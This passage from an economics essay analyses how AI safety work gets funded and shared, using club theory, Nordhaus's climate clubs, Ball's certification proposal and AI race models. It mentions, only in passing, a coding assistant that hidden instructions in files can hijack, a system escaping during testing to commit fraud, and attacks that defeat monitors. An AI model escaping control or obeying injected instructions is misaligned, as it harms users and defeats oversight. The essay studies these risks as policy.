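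Members can also differ in how much crowding they cause. A developer with poor security adds more risk than a careful one. It may even be worth paying a developer with years of detailed accident records to join. Ellickson and colleagues allow for this by letting membership prices be positive, zero or negative. In *Consumption Externalities, Rental Markets and Purchase Clubs*, Scotchmer (2003) interprets a negative price as compensation for a member whose presence benefits the others.

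But prices can only reflect characteristics that the club can observe. *Club theory* (Sandler and Tschirhart, 1997), a survey of the field thirty years after Buchanan, lists hidden information among the subjects that club theorists had begun to analyse but needed to study further. Hidden information seems especially troublesome for safety clubs. If everyone pays the same fee, membership is most worthwhile for developers that need the most help and have little to lose from a leak, which are the members a club would most like to charge extra.

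Some safety measures become more useful to each member as the club grows. A pool of accident reports, for example, becomes more informative as more developers contribute. Each new member also reduces the others' share of the costs, so the club should try to recruit every developer, at least until the risk of leaks outweighs the value of another set of reports.

### Why ownership decides who gains

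The developers' club can serve its members well because they own it, but users often have to buy safety from a company they don't own. Suppose one such company develops a tool that detects failures in AI models and sells it to the six users from the earlier example. Three of them gain $15 \ln G$ from the tool and three gain $5 \ln G$, where $G$ is now the amount of safety work that goes into it. There is no crowding, so serving another user costs nothing. The company has to charge everyone the same price.

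To sell to all six users, the company could charge at most $5 \ln G$, the most a low-value user will pay. Revenue would be $30 \ln G$, and the company would provide 30 units for a profit of 72.0. Or it could charge $15 \ln G$ and sell only to the three high-value users. Revenue would be $45 \ln G$, and it would provide 45 units for a profit of 126.3. It chooses the higher price.

This shuts out three users who would each gain 19.0 from a tool that already exists and that they could use at no cost to anyone. The other three each pay 57.1, which is what the tool is worth to them, so all six users have a net gain of zero. They are much worse off than in the pure public good model, even though there is more than four times as much safety. In that model, the same users gained 138.2 from 10 units, which the developers paid for out of self-interest.

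| Arrangement | Units of safety | Users served | Users' net gain | Seller's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller charges one price | 45 | 3 | 0 | 126.3 | 126.3 |
| Seller must serve everyone at one price | 30 | 6 | 102.0 | 72.0 | 174.1 |
| Seller charges each user a different price | 60 | 6 | 0 | 185.7 | 185.7 |
| Users own the club | 60 | 6 | 185.7 | none | 185.7 |

A rule requiring the company to serve everyone at one price would reduce safety by a third but increase total satisfaction, because the three low-value users would get the tool and the other three would pay less. A regulator that considered only the amount of work put into the tool would conclude that the rule had done harm.

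If the company knew what the tool was worth to each user and could charge accordingly, it would exclude nobody and provide the level that is best for the six users as a group. Economists have long debated how much this should reassure us. Demsetz (1970), in *The Private Production of Public Goods*, argued that private companies can supply such goods efficiently if they can exclude non-buyers and charge different people different prices. Dagobert Brito and William Oakland analysed the monopoly case in 1980. Copyright raises the same issue, since copying a song doesn't use it up, and Conley and Yoo, in *Nonrivalry and Price Discrimination in Copyright Economics*, model sellers who can match prices to buyers either perfectly or only roughly. With perfect matching, though, the seller in the example keeps the entire gain, so provision can be efficient and still leave users no better off.

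If the users own the club and share its costs in proportion to value, they also provide 60 units, but they keep the 185.7 themselves. Each high-value user pays 15 and nets 46.4, and each low-value user pays 5 and nets 15.5. According to Marciano (2021), in *Retrospectives*, Buchanan invented clubs to allow individual prices of this kind. He rejected the idea that an outside observer could read people's preferences and calculate what was best for society. He wanted an arrangement in which each person paid exactly as much as they wished to.

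Proportional shares also help the members agree. A high-value user paying a quarter of the cost of each extra unit and a low-value user paying a twelfth both want the club to stop at 60 units. If everyone paid a sixth, the high-value users would want 90 units and the low-value users 30, and with three votes on each side, the club would be deadlocked.

But members can still gain by understating how much they value the good, as they could under Lindahl's personal prices. Exclusion stops people from refusing to pay, but it does little to stop understatement, because the club also wants members who really do value the good less and can't tell them apart from those who are lying.

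An equal fee avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on what anyone says. In the example, all six users would still join at a fee of 10 for 60 units, so the club would lose nothing in total. But if the low-value users gained only $2 \ln G$, the best level would be 51 units and the equal fee would be 8.5. Those users would refuse to join because the tool would be worth only 7.9 to them. Peter Norman showed in 2004 that if a planner can't observe people's values or force them to take part, and has to cover the cost, then in a large population it can do little better than offer a fixed amount at a fixed fee and exclude anyone who won't pay. Some wasteful exclusion is therefore likely under any owner, because letting non-payers in would remove the other users' reason to pay.

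Users gain less from sharing a subscription than from owning the tool. Scotchmer's 2003 paper considers friends who jointly buy one copy of a piece of software. The seller makes the same profit as it would without sharing, provided that buyers form the groups that suit them best and the seller can set its price by group size. Under those conditions, three hospitals sharing one licence would just face a higher price for it. They would do better if they could bargain over fees, but the seller in this simple model doesn't allow that.

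Competition between sellers can bring prices down, but it may mean paying for the same safety work more than once. Scotchmer's 1985 paper notes that having several facilities is usually efficient when they get congested, because building another is better than enduring the crowds. This applies to testing companies, whose staff can only do so many tests. But if two companies each spend 45 to build similar detection tools that never get crowded, one of the two investments is largely wasted. User ownership therefore seems most valuable for safety measures that are expensive to develop and almost free to copy.

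### Excludability as a choice

The example assumes that the laboratory and the company keep non-payers out. In practice they have to decide whether to, and exclusion has costs, such as licensing, access controls and lawyers. The four developers gain 25.5 in total by forming a club instead of free-riding on each other. If excluding non-payers costs more than that, they should publish their work.

In *Beyond Private or Public*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) build a model in which each company chooses how excludable to make its language model. The company keeps restricting access until the extra profit today equals what it expects to lose in future users, technology and reputation. Openness attracts users and developers, and lets the company absorb more of what other companies learn. Zhang and Zhang conclude that companies restrict access too much because they ignore how openness benefits others.

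The idea that excludability is a decision is useful, but the paper's conclusion depends on the doubtful assumption that openness does not affect harm. In its formula, the harm from a model grows with the model's use and market share and falls with spending on safety, regardless of openness. Yet the paper rates the two real models whose weights anyone can download as high misuse risks and the three closed ones as low risks. If openness adds to harm, as those ratings imply, companies may be restricting access too little in some cases.

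Their Public Goods Index, which attempts to measure openness, is much weaker than their theory. It is the simple average of three scores between 0 and 1: how little users congest the model, how freely people can get it, and its benefits to others minus its harms. Using data from 2022 to 2024, they give Meta's Llama 0.767, Alibaba's Qwen 0.633, Claude 0.537, Gemini 0.520 and ChatGPT 0.383. They also calculate that OpenAI's score fell from 0.86 for GPT-2 in 2019 to 0.37 for GPT-4 in 2023. The exact numbers mean very little, but the direction is believable, since OpenAI released GPT-2's weights and sold access to GPT-4.

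Four of the five models' capacity scores are marked as assumed. Qwen gets the worst possible score for user load because people have downloaded it 40 million times. ChatGPT gets the same score for 1.6 billion monthly visits, but someone running a downloaded copy of Qwen on their own computer doesn't slow anyone else down. If Qwen had Llama's congestion score, its index would be 0.867 and it would come first. The text attributes Llama's lead to an exceptionally high score for its effects on others, but the table gives Llama 0.55 and Qwen 0.60. Zhang and Zhang varied the weights, and the two open models stayed on top in over 95% of their trials, but varying the weights doesn't correct errors in the scores themselves.

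Their simulation of government policy is similarly speculative. In it, a tax on harm raised the welfare measure by 11%, but subsidies for openness raised it by only about 2.5%, since publishing more doesn't by itself make anyone more careful.

A developer can usually share part of a safety method and restrict the rest. For example, it could publish a description of a monitoring technique, sell software that implements it, and show the list of attacks that defeat it only to vetted partners. A club could also keep its results private for a year and then publish them. This would reduce the waste caused by exclusion but also make membership less valuable, since outsiders could wait. The delay would probably work best for information that goes out of date quickly, such as a list of accounts that attackers are using this week, which is worth paying for now but will be worth little next year. Outsiders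 would have less reason to pay for a better way to train honest models, since it may still be useful after the wait.

### When keeping people out stops working

Membership fees can make people take account of their effects on each other, but only if they all belong to the club. Scotchmer (2003) states that the effects must be confined to a finite group that could form a club. Loud music among housemates meets this condition, but the harm from an AI model that helps someone make a weapon does not, because the potential victims include people who have never heard of the developer.

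The club that the six users own provides 60 units because that is best for its members. If bystanders gained $200 \ln G$ from the same work, the best level for users and bystanders together would be 260 units, but the club can't charge the bystanders for the other 200. The club model therefore explains why a company might pay for a reliable coding assistant, but it explains much less about who would pay to prevent a pandemic.

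Leaks also weaken the club by making it more attractive to stay outside. Suppose three developers run the laboratory and produce 30 units, and some of their work leaks to the fourth. If the fourth could use 14.7 of those units for free, its satisfaction would be 26.9, the same as if it joined and paid its share. Once about half the club's work leaks, then, the fourth has no reason to join. The others then have the same incentive to stay out, and the club starts to behave like the pure public good model. Blomquist and colleagues expect patents and secrecy to restrict safety techniques only temporarily, which suggests that this will happen to many methods eventually. Software that customers can use only on the vendor's own servers should stay exclusive longer than an idea that can be described in a research paper.

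The most serious problem arises when safety depends on the least careful developer. Suppose three developers have paid 10 each for a safeguard against misuse, which brings their own models to 30 units of safety. They withhold it from a fourth developer that hasn't paid, and the fourth builds its own safeguard, which provides only 10 units. Attackers use the fourth developer's model, so everyone has only 10 units of safety, and the three members each have a satisfaction of 13.0, the same as if they had never formed a club.

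If the members gave the safeguard to the fourth developer for free, the overall level would rise to 30 and each member's satisfaction would rise to 24.0. They can exclude the non-payer, but they would be worse off if they did. The fourth developer can work this out. If it refuses to pay until the members share the safeguard anyway, its satisfaction is 34.0, compared with 26.9 if it had joined and paid. The threat of exclusion that held the original club together isn't credible here. A safeguard of this kind is excludable by the usual definition, because its owners could withhold it at reasonable cost, but it is closer to a public good for predicting who will pay.

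Club theory often recommends that similar people group together, which makes this problem easy to overlook. Cornes and Sandler (1996), in *The Theory of Externalities, Public Goods, and Club Goods*, report a result by Scotchmer and Wooders that mixed clubs can do as well as clubs of people with the same tastes, but not better. Careful developers might reasonably form their own club to share a testing laboratory, but such a club would be a poor way to share a safeguard that attackers can avoid by switching models.

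The members could instead charge the least careful developer a lower fee, or none. But using the same prices or taxes both to raise money and to help those who can't or won't pay creates distortions. Scotchmer (2002), in *Local public goods and clubs*, notes that much of the research on clubs and local public services concerns these distortions.

Ellickson and colleagues' 1997 paper suggests that flexible fees can make it cheaper to bring in unwilling members. In one example, two kinds of tenants can share a house that costs 2 to build, but only one kind prefers mixed houses. A subsidy of about 0.17 per house is enough to bring them together if the two kinds can pay different rents, but the subsidy has to be 1 if everyone pays the same rent. Similarly, a safety club recruiting a reluctant competitor would want to be free to charge it less than everyone else. But if developers can get a discount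 by being careless, some will have a reason to stay careless until the club makes an offer.

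## Mixed goods that tie a private reward to public safety

A developer may do safety work without joining any club if the work also saves it money. Suppose it trains a coding assistant to ignore hidden instructions in the files it reads. Its customers suffer fewer security breaches, so the developer spends less on repairs and support. Criminals also find it harder to use the assistant to attack people who have never paid the developer. Cornes and Sandler modelled mixed goods of this kind in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods* (1984).

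### Why a private return helps but leaves a gap

In their model, each unit of an activity costs $p$. It produces $\beta$ units of a benefit $x$ that only the buyer enjoys and $\gamma$ units of a benefit $Z$ that everyone shares. If one more unit of $x$ is worth $v_x$ to the buyer and one more unit of $Z$ is worth $v_Z$, the buyer stops when

$$\beta v_x + \gamma v_Z = p$$

The best level for everyone satisfies

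$$\beta v_x + \gamma \sum_j v_{Z,j} = p$$

where the sum runs over everybody who shares $Z$. The private return counts in full in both conditions. But the buyer still ignores what the public benefit is worth to other people, and a larger $\beta$ doesn't change that. With $\beta$ at zero, this is the pure public good model again.

Suppose each of the four developers in the running example still gains $10 \ln G$ from the total amount of safety, and also saves $5 \ln g_i$ in repairs and support through its own safety work, $g_i$. Each does 7.5 units, so the voluntary total rises from 10 to 30. The savings also raise the best level for developers and users together from 100 to 120. The shortfall is still 90 units, and at the voluntary level one more unit costs 1 and is worth 4. Cornes and Sandler measure free-riding by the ratio of the voluntary level to the best one, which improves here from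 10% to 25%.

The private return also changes who contributes. In the pure public good model, one developer might do all the work, but here a developer that did none would lose its own savings, so all four take part. Government purchases also no longer displace private work one for one. If the government taxed the developers to buy 4 units, they would cut their own work by only 1.2, and the total would rise by 2.8. Cornes and Sandler similarly note that Warr's neutrality result fails for national saving if people save for themselves as well as for future generations.

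A developer might even do more safety work when its competitors do more. This can happen if the private and public benefits are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. Cornes and Sandler's example is NATO. In the 1960s the alliance relied on nuclear deterrence, which protected every member, so an ally could spend less when the others spent more. After 1973, under a doctrine of flexible response, European members had to prepare for a conventional war on their own soil and needed their own forces as well as the deterrent. Murdoch and Sandler predicted that allies would then cut their spending less when others spent more, or even raise it, and data from nine allies strongly supported this prediction.

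An AI developer's good safety record may be worth more once businesses trust AI enough to buy a lot of it. But if customers simply pick the safest developer, the record loses value as competitors catch up.

### Rewards that only members receive

Cornes and Sandler treat the private return as a fixed feature of the activity, but Olson thought organisations could create one. He argued that large groups overcome free-riding by giving contributors a selective benefit, a reward that only they receive. Doctors, for example, joined medical societies partly for help in defending malpractice suits, and the societies could use the membership fees to lobby for all doctors, including non-members.

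The developers' joint laboratory held together because it could keep its results from outsiders. When safety benefits everyone, a club can't withhold that benefit from developers that leave. If one developer leaves a club of four and the other three stay and provide 30 units of safety, its satisfaction is 34.0, compared with 26.9 inside the club. A benefit reserved for members removes the gain from leaving if it is worth more than 7.1 to each of them.

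Smaller clubs need smaller rewards. A club of three needs about 6 per member, and a club of two needs about 0.6 if the four developers would otherwise share 10 units equally. The reward must be larger when members agree to provide more. If the four agreed on 100 units instead of 40, a developer that left would save 25 and still benefit from the other 75, so the reward would have to exceed 22.1.

These figures are net of what members pay for the reward. If the club charges 8 for insurance worth 8, a developer that leaves loses the insurance but saves the fee, so it still gains 7.1 by leaving. The club therefore needs a reward it can supply much more cheaply than anyone else, or an outsider to pay for it. For four members, the reward must be worth at least 28.5 more in total than it costs them. The six users could afford this, since going from 10 to 40 units raises their satisfaction by 83.2,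 but each would prefer that the others pay.

A penalty on non-members works as well as a reward for members and can be much cheaper, because it is only imposed on developers that leave. If every developer believes it will lose 7.2 by leaving, they all stay and no penalty is due.

### Nordhaus's climate club

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) applied this idea to greenhouse gas emissions. Countries would agree on a minimum carbon price, which each could reach through a tax or a market in emission permits. Members would charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

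His starting point closely resembles the developers' problem. In a simple version of the model, where countries differ only in size and don't cooperate, the average carbon price is the efficient price multiplied by the sum of the countries' squared shares of world output. This gives 10% of the efficient price with ten equal countries, and about 12% with actual national outputs. Agreements without penalties help little, because only groups of two or three countries are stable. Ten identical countries would form five pairs and reach a fifth of the efficient price. As a group grows, its carbon price rises further above what each country would choose alone, so leaving becomes more tempting.

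The tariff works because it penalizes countries through trade, which is separate from the climate problem. Countries gain so much from trade that the risk of losing part of it can outweigh the savings from polluting. Nordhaus considered taxing imports by their carbon content instead, but found that this would do little to persuade countries to join. For example, coal-fired power stations are a major source of American emissions, but the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity.

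He tested the club in a model of 15 regions, with four carbon prices and tariffs from 0 to 10%. In one example, the carbon price is $25 per ton of carbon dioxide and all other high-income countries have joined. Joining would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off without a tariff, but $44.1 billion better off with a 4% tariff.

Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. Even when Nordhaus started the simulation with the countries that had binding commitments under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty without penalties, the group always collapsed. At a carbon price of $12.50 or $25 per ton, tariffs of 2–3% were enough to bring in every region and capture all the possible gains. At $50, a tariff of 5% or more captured over 90% of the gains. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region, because a higher carbon price makes membership more expensive while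 the harm from a given tariff stays the same. The penalty is also weaker when few countries join, because fewer countries charge the tariff.

A safety club for AI would face the same difficulty. Developers who would run a few tests to avoid a tariff or keep market access may not be willing to delay a valuable model by six months for the same reason. The scientists who met in Venice suggested making market access conditional on meeting safety standards. Nordhaus's results imply that this would work well only if the market were large and the standards fairly modest.

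### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a reward instead of a penalty. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies, meet its standards and undergo annual audits. In return, victims could not sue the developer for compensation under tort law if someone else misused its model to harm them.

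The protection would not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as fraud committed by a system that escapes during testing. Laws on civil rights and consumer protection would still apply in full.

Ball thinks tort law is a poor way to govern misuse because intelligence, like electricity, has too many uses for its supplier to be responsible for all of them. Victims of phone fraud, for example, can't sue the telephone company. Victims also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Most cases end in settlement or dismissal, so courts set few precedents that developers could use to judge how much care is enough. He argues that one bad ruling could set the American AI industry back by many months.

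California has since passed a much weaker version of the bargain. The bill, SB 813, was sponsored by Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) explains that the March 2025 version gave civil immunity for harm caused by certified models. BillTrack50 describes a version in which courts would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless someone showed otherwise. A committee held the bill back in May 2025.

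Audits are voluntary under the California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. If someone sues a company over harm from its model, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) says the exact meaning of this phrase is unclear, but that courts may count an audit in the company's favour. This reward will change developers' behaviour only if it is worth more than the extra work, and they can't yet tell what it is worth. The state has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for its approved auditors, so a court ruling on what the phrase means is probably some way off.

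### Who pays for the reward

In Nordhaus's club, countries that stay out pay tariffs, which he calculates are roughly fair. If the United States stayed out, its extra emissions would do about $16 billion of harm a year to other countries at $25 per ton, and a 2% tariff would cost it $10 billion. The tariffs also waste a little trade. With a 6% tariff and a $50 carbon price, two regions stay out and the waste is $0.7 billion a year, compared with gains of $228 billion. The burden is uneven. South Africa often loses whether it joins or not, because its economy is carbon-intensive.

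Under Ball's proposal, victims of misuse would lose the right to compensation from the developer. Many of them would be bystanders, the people a safety club most needs to protect. They would lose less than the developer gains, since Ball reports that only about half the money from tort awards reaches victims and the rest goes to lawyers and administration. He notes that a US government programme for people injured by vaccines delivers about 85%. A similar fund for victims of AI misuse would address much of this problem, but his outline doesn't include one.

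The protection could also reduce safety work. Developers who have to pay for harm have a private reason to prevent it. Suppose liability raises each developer's stake in safety from $10 \ln G$ to $25 \ln G$. The four would then provide 25 units between them. If all four became certified, they would lose the extra stake and do only what the standard required. A standard of 10 units each would raise the total to 40, but 5 units each would lower it to 20.

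Ball could reply that real liability is much weaker and less predictable than this. If liability raised each stake to only $15 \ln G$, developers would provide 15 units in total without certification, and even the standard of 5 units each would be an improvement. The case for his proposal therefore depends heavily on how much care the threat of lawsuits produces now, which nobody has measured well.

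The comparison with telephones is less convincing. A telephone company can't easily tell a fraudulent call from an honest one, but an AI developer can often screen requests and refuse the dangerous ones. Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit requests as a task that only the developer could take primary responsibility for. If developers can prevent some misuse at low cost, holding them liable for it is more reasonable than he suggests.

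Ball also offers versions with weaker protection. Above a threshold, for example $500 million of property damage, the developer could get only a presumption of reasonable care or no protection at all. This would keep the incentive to prevent catastrophes, at least for companies rich enough to pay for the damage. He accepts that some developers might not join if the protection became too weak.

### When outsiders form a rival club

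A selective benefit is effective only if developers can't get it elsewhere for less work. If a second certifier offers the same legal protection for 2.5 units of work instead of 10, a developer that switches while the other three stay gains 5.4. Making the protection more valuable doesn't discourage switching, because the developer gets it from either certifier.

Ball wants several certifiers to compete, partly to keep costs down and partly to find out which methods work. To guard against laxity, he would let the commission revoke the licence of any certifier it finds negligent, and every developer that certifier approved would then lose its protection. Careful companies would have a reason to avoid a lax certifier, since they could lose their own protection after another client's accident.

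This works better when the reward is larger. If the protection is worth 7.2, the developer in the example will switch to the lax certifier unless it expects at least a 75% chance of revocation. If the protection is worth 54, a 10% chance is enough to deter it. But protection that valuable probably also takes more from victims. Ball calls revocation a "blunt instrument" for serious misconduct, and a commission might hesitate to use it on a certifier that serves several of the largest developers.

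Nordhaus's simulations allowed only one club, because 15 regions could be divided into clubs in about a trillion ways. For AI, two large states could run rival clubs, each for its own developers, and a developer that lost access to one market would still have the other. Nordhaus also assumed that non-members would not retaliate with tariffs of their own, and proposed changing trade law to forbid such tariffs. He presents the club as an extended example rather than a specific proposal, and warns that it could endanger a trading system that took decades to build.

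### Whether members are safer or only compliant

Nordhaus's club requires members to have a carbon price of at least $25, which is simple to check, and burning less coal reduces emissions wherever it happens. AI safety has no comparable single measure. A developer could pass every test in a standard and still release a dangerous model if the standard didn't cover the danger.

California's rules show how easily certification can end up measuring paperwork. According to Mondaq, the audits they cover examine the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. A companion law, AB 1405, requires the auditor to report whether the company followed its own safety standards, so a company with weak standards could do well on that point. AB 1405 does make it harder for a company to choose a friendly auditor, because auditors can't evaluate their own earlier work or have a financial interest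 likely to affect their judgement.

The state may go further. Auditors approved under SB 813 must show that they can assess AI risks themselves, and Newsom has asked for advice on placing them inside the leading developers. Ball suggests that lawmakers could eventually judge certifiers by results, such as how many injuries and losses the models they approve cause. This could work for fraud or break-ins, which happen often enough to be counted. But it would be a poor measure of catastrophic risk, because a lax certifier and a strict one might both go years without a catastrophe.

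## Race models in which safety costs a developer its lead

A month of testing costs a developer the testers' wages and gives competitors a month to catch up. The public good model included only the wages. Suppose each unit of safety in the running example still costs 1 but also moves 1 in sales from the careful developer to its competitors. A developer then stops adding safety where $10/G = 2$, and the voluntary level falls from 10 units to 5. The best level for the four together is still 40, because the competitors gain what the careful developer loses. If all four slowed down equally, none would fall behind the others.

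Race models describe this competition for position. They assume that developers can go faster by taking fewer precautions, and usually that whoever finishes first wins a large prize. Their results show only what would happen if developers faced the assumed prizes and risks, which nobody has measured for real AI companies.

### How teams race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and $1 - e$ to every other team, where $e$ is the "enmity" between them. A disaster leaves every team with 0.

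Take four teams with $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$, none of which knows anyone's capability, including its own. If they all choose full safety, each has a 25% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.25. A team that cuts its safety to 0.9 raises its chance of winning to 30% and its payoff to 0.27, even though its AI would now cause a disaster one time in ten. The others have the same incentive, and they all keep cutting until a further cut would add more risk than it is worth, at

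$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at full safety if $\mu$ is at least $en$. Here that gives a safety level of 0.5. Each team still wins a quarter of the time, so the cuts have gained nobody anything, and half of all races now end in disaster. Full safety would cost the teams nothing if they could agree on it, because it would lower all their scores equally. In the pure public good model, by contrast, somebody always has to pay for the work.

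Adding teams lowers safety further. With two teams instead of four, the formula gives full safety. A team in a crowded race is unlikely to win, so it seldom suffers the consequences of its own low safety level, but it gains just as much speed by cutting safety.

More surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities also increases the risk. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take more risks to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but it has to be careless enough to keep the second team from overtaking it. If its lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, it can afford a safety level of 0.6. The second team would have to drop to 0.3 to win, for a payoff of 0.3, which is no better than it gets by letting the leader win. With a smaller lead, the leader would have to take more risk. The risks of disaster with $\mu = 2$ are:

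| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Four teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| Four teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 36% | 39% |

Extra teams can, however, make the race safer when capability matters much more than precautions and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team that skimps on precautions is then less likely to win. For example, with $\mu = 4$ and enmity of 0.5, the risk of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 3.1% with four.

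Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and building trust between them. They also suggest that teams keep their capabilities secret in some situations, though they note that secrecy makes trust harder to build. The case for secrecy is weak. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) describes a later model in which publishing capabilities reduces the risk, unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

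### Two thresholds in an evolutionary race

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, let developers learn by copying whichever competitors do best. Two developers race over many rounds. A safe developer pays a cost $c$ per round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at speed $s$, which is greater than 1. (In this model $s$ stands for speed.) Each round they divide a market worth $b$ in proportion to their speeds. If nobody checks for unsafe development, as Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, assume, a round pays:

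| | Competitor is safe | Competitor is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | $\frac{b}{2} - c$ | $\frac{b}{s+1} - c$ |
| **Unsafe** | $\frac{sb}{s+1}$ | $\frac{b}{2}$ |

The first to complete $W$ steps also wins a prize $B$, which developers share if they finish together. An unsafe developer loses all its winnings in a disaster with probability $p_r$. Han and colleagues use $b = 4$, $c = 1$, $s = 1.5$, $W = 100$ and $B = 10{,}000$. With a 60% risk of disaster, a developer's average payoff per round, including the prize, is:

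| | Competitor is safe | Competitor is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 51.0 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 61.0 | 30.8 |

This race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer earns more by being unsafe, whatever its competitor does, but both would earn more if both were safe than if both were unsafe.

When the prize is much larger than the income from the rounds, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if

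$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{s}$$

but copying the most successful developers spreads safe behaviour only if

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}$$

If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, safety is collectively better once the risk exceeds 33%, but developers adopt it only once the risk exceeds 78%. Between 67% and 78%, neither of two safe developers would gain by becoming unsafe. But a safe developer competing with an unsafe one gets almost nothing, so imitation still favours being unsafe. With five developers, the 78% threshold rises to 94%, because one unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from all the others.

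When the risk of disaster is below 33%, the model treats cutting corners as good for the developers as a group. Han and colleagues call this range the "innovation zone", which seems a strange name for a range that includes races with a 30% chance of disaster. They get this result partly because they average payoffs over the rounds a race takes. Two unsafe developers finish in two-thirds of the time, so the same prize is worth 50% more per round. If developers cared only about what they won in a single race, however long it took, the lower threshold would fall almost to zero and the upper one to 67%. Private and collective interest would then conflict at almost any risk up to 67%.

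It also depends on who suffers the disaster. In the main version, only the unsafe developer suffers it, so avoiding a disaster is a private good. The 2020 paper defends this by arguing that AI risk falls more on individual developers and users than on everyone collectively. That may be fair when a product damages its maker's reputation, but not when it helps someone start a pandemic. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which the disaster takes the safe competitor's payoff too. In a short race, both thresholds stayed the same because a safe developer that has lost to an unsafe one has a payoff of only 0.6 left to lose, as the table shows. Neither version includes losses to bystanders. Including them would lower the risk at which safety becomes better for society.

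The advice changes in a long race, where the income from each round matters more than the distant prize. With the figures above, precautions halve two safe developers' income, so in the model they would be better off skipping them unless the risk exceeded 50%. But developers that start safe and then copy each other's last move stay safe once the risk exceeds 25%. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races. This conclusion is again based only on the developers' welfare.

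Han and colleagues built the model because data on the AI race were hard to get, so the 33% and 78% are not estimates of how much danger real developers would accept. To use them that way, someone would have to measure how much speed a developer gains by skipping precautions and how likely a disaster is when it skips them.

### Whether a worse disaster deters racing

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a worse disaster makes teams more careful because it lowers enmity, which measures how bad losing the race is compared with a disaster. If winning is worth 100, losing 0 and a disaster −100, enmity is 0.5. If the disaster is worth −900 instead, enmity falls to 0.1.

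*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. When all players share the catastrophe and the winner gains a large advantage, they race as if the risk weren't there, however large it is. The two conclusions can both hold if developers differ in whether they think their own restraint would prevent the disaster. A developer that expects a competitor to cause the same disaster anyway can ignore how large it would be, since it suffers the loss whether it races or not. A developer that could prevent the disaster by being careful has more reason to do so when the disaster would be larger.

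Other work disputes that racing is in anyone's interest. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the race to artificial general intelligence, a system that could do most intellectual work, looks like a prisoner's dilemma to those who favour racing. It argues that they may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could push countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. If this is right, governments would need to rely less on penalties and more on convincing each other of the danger.

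### What the proposed remedies do inside the models

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which developers can agree beforehand to be safe. If one of them breaks the agreement, its competitor or an outside institution slows it down. A developer that refuses to sign faces no penalty, but those willing to sign also skip safety precautions when they compete with it, so refusing gives it no speed advantage. Their restraint is excludable because they offer it only to other signatories.

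In the simulations, this arrangement reduces unsafe behaviour where safety is collectively better but developers would otherwise avoid it. It also leaves developers free to take risks where risk-taking is collectively better. Punishing all unsafe behaviour suppresses those risks too, which is a loss in the model.

The main difficulty is the punishment, which reduces an unsafe developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If punishing a cheat slows the punisher by the same amount, some developers sign and cheat anyway. The 2020 paper suggests reporting misconduct to the authorities or the media, or refusing to collaborate with unsafe companies. It's hard to believe that a refusal to collaborate would slow a leading developer by two-thirds, although a government could certainly do that. Safe developers could instead reward each other by sharing knowledge or staff, and the paper finds that this doesn't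 suppress beneficial risk-taking.

If the winner shares the prize, losing is less bad, so developers have less reason to take risks to win. Under a windfall clause, developers promise to donate much of any extremely large profit from AI to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead, enmity is 1, and both teams value donated profits at 80% of what they would be worth to the winner. Without the clause, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and its expected payoff is 0.3 while the second team's is 0. If the winner has to donate 75% of the prize, the second team gains too little from overtaking to justify the extra risk, so the leader can choose full safety. The leader's expected payoff rises to 0.85 and the second team's to 0.6.

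The clause makes everyone safer, including developers that haven't signed it, so each would rather wait for the others to sign. Bova and colleagues propose that it take effect only if every competitor signs. That removes the reason to wait, but it lets any developer block the agreement. A leader so far ahead that it can already be fully safe without losing its lead would only give up profits by joining. The winner might also be powerful enough to ignore a court that ordered it to pay. Bova and colleagues argue that developers have so much to gain that they'll look for credible ways to commit, but they may not find any.

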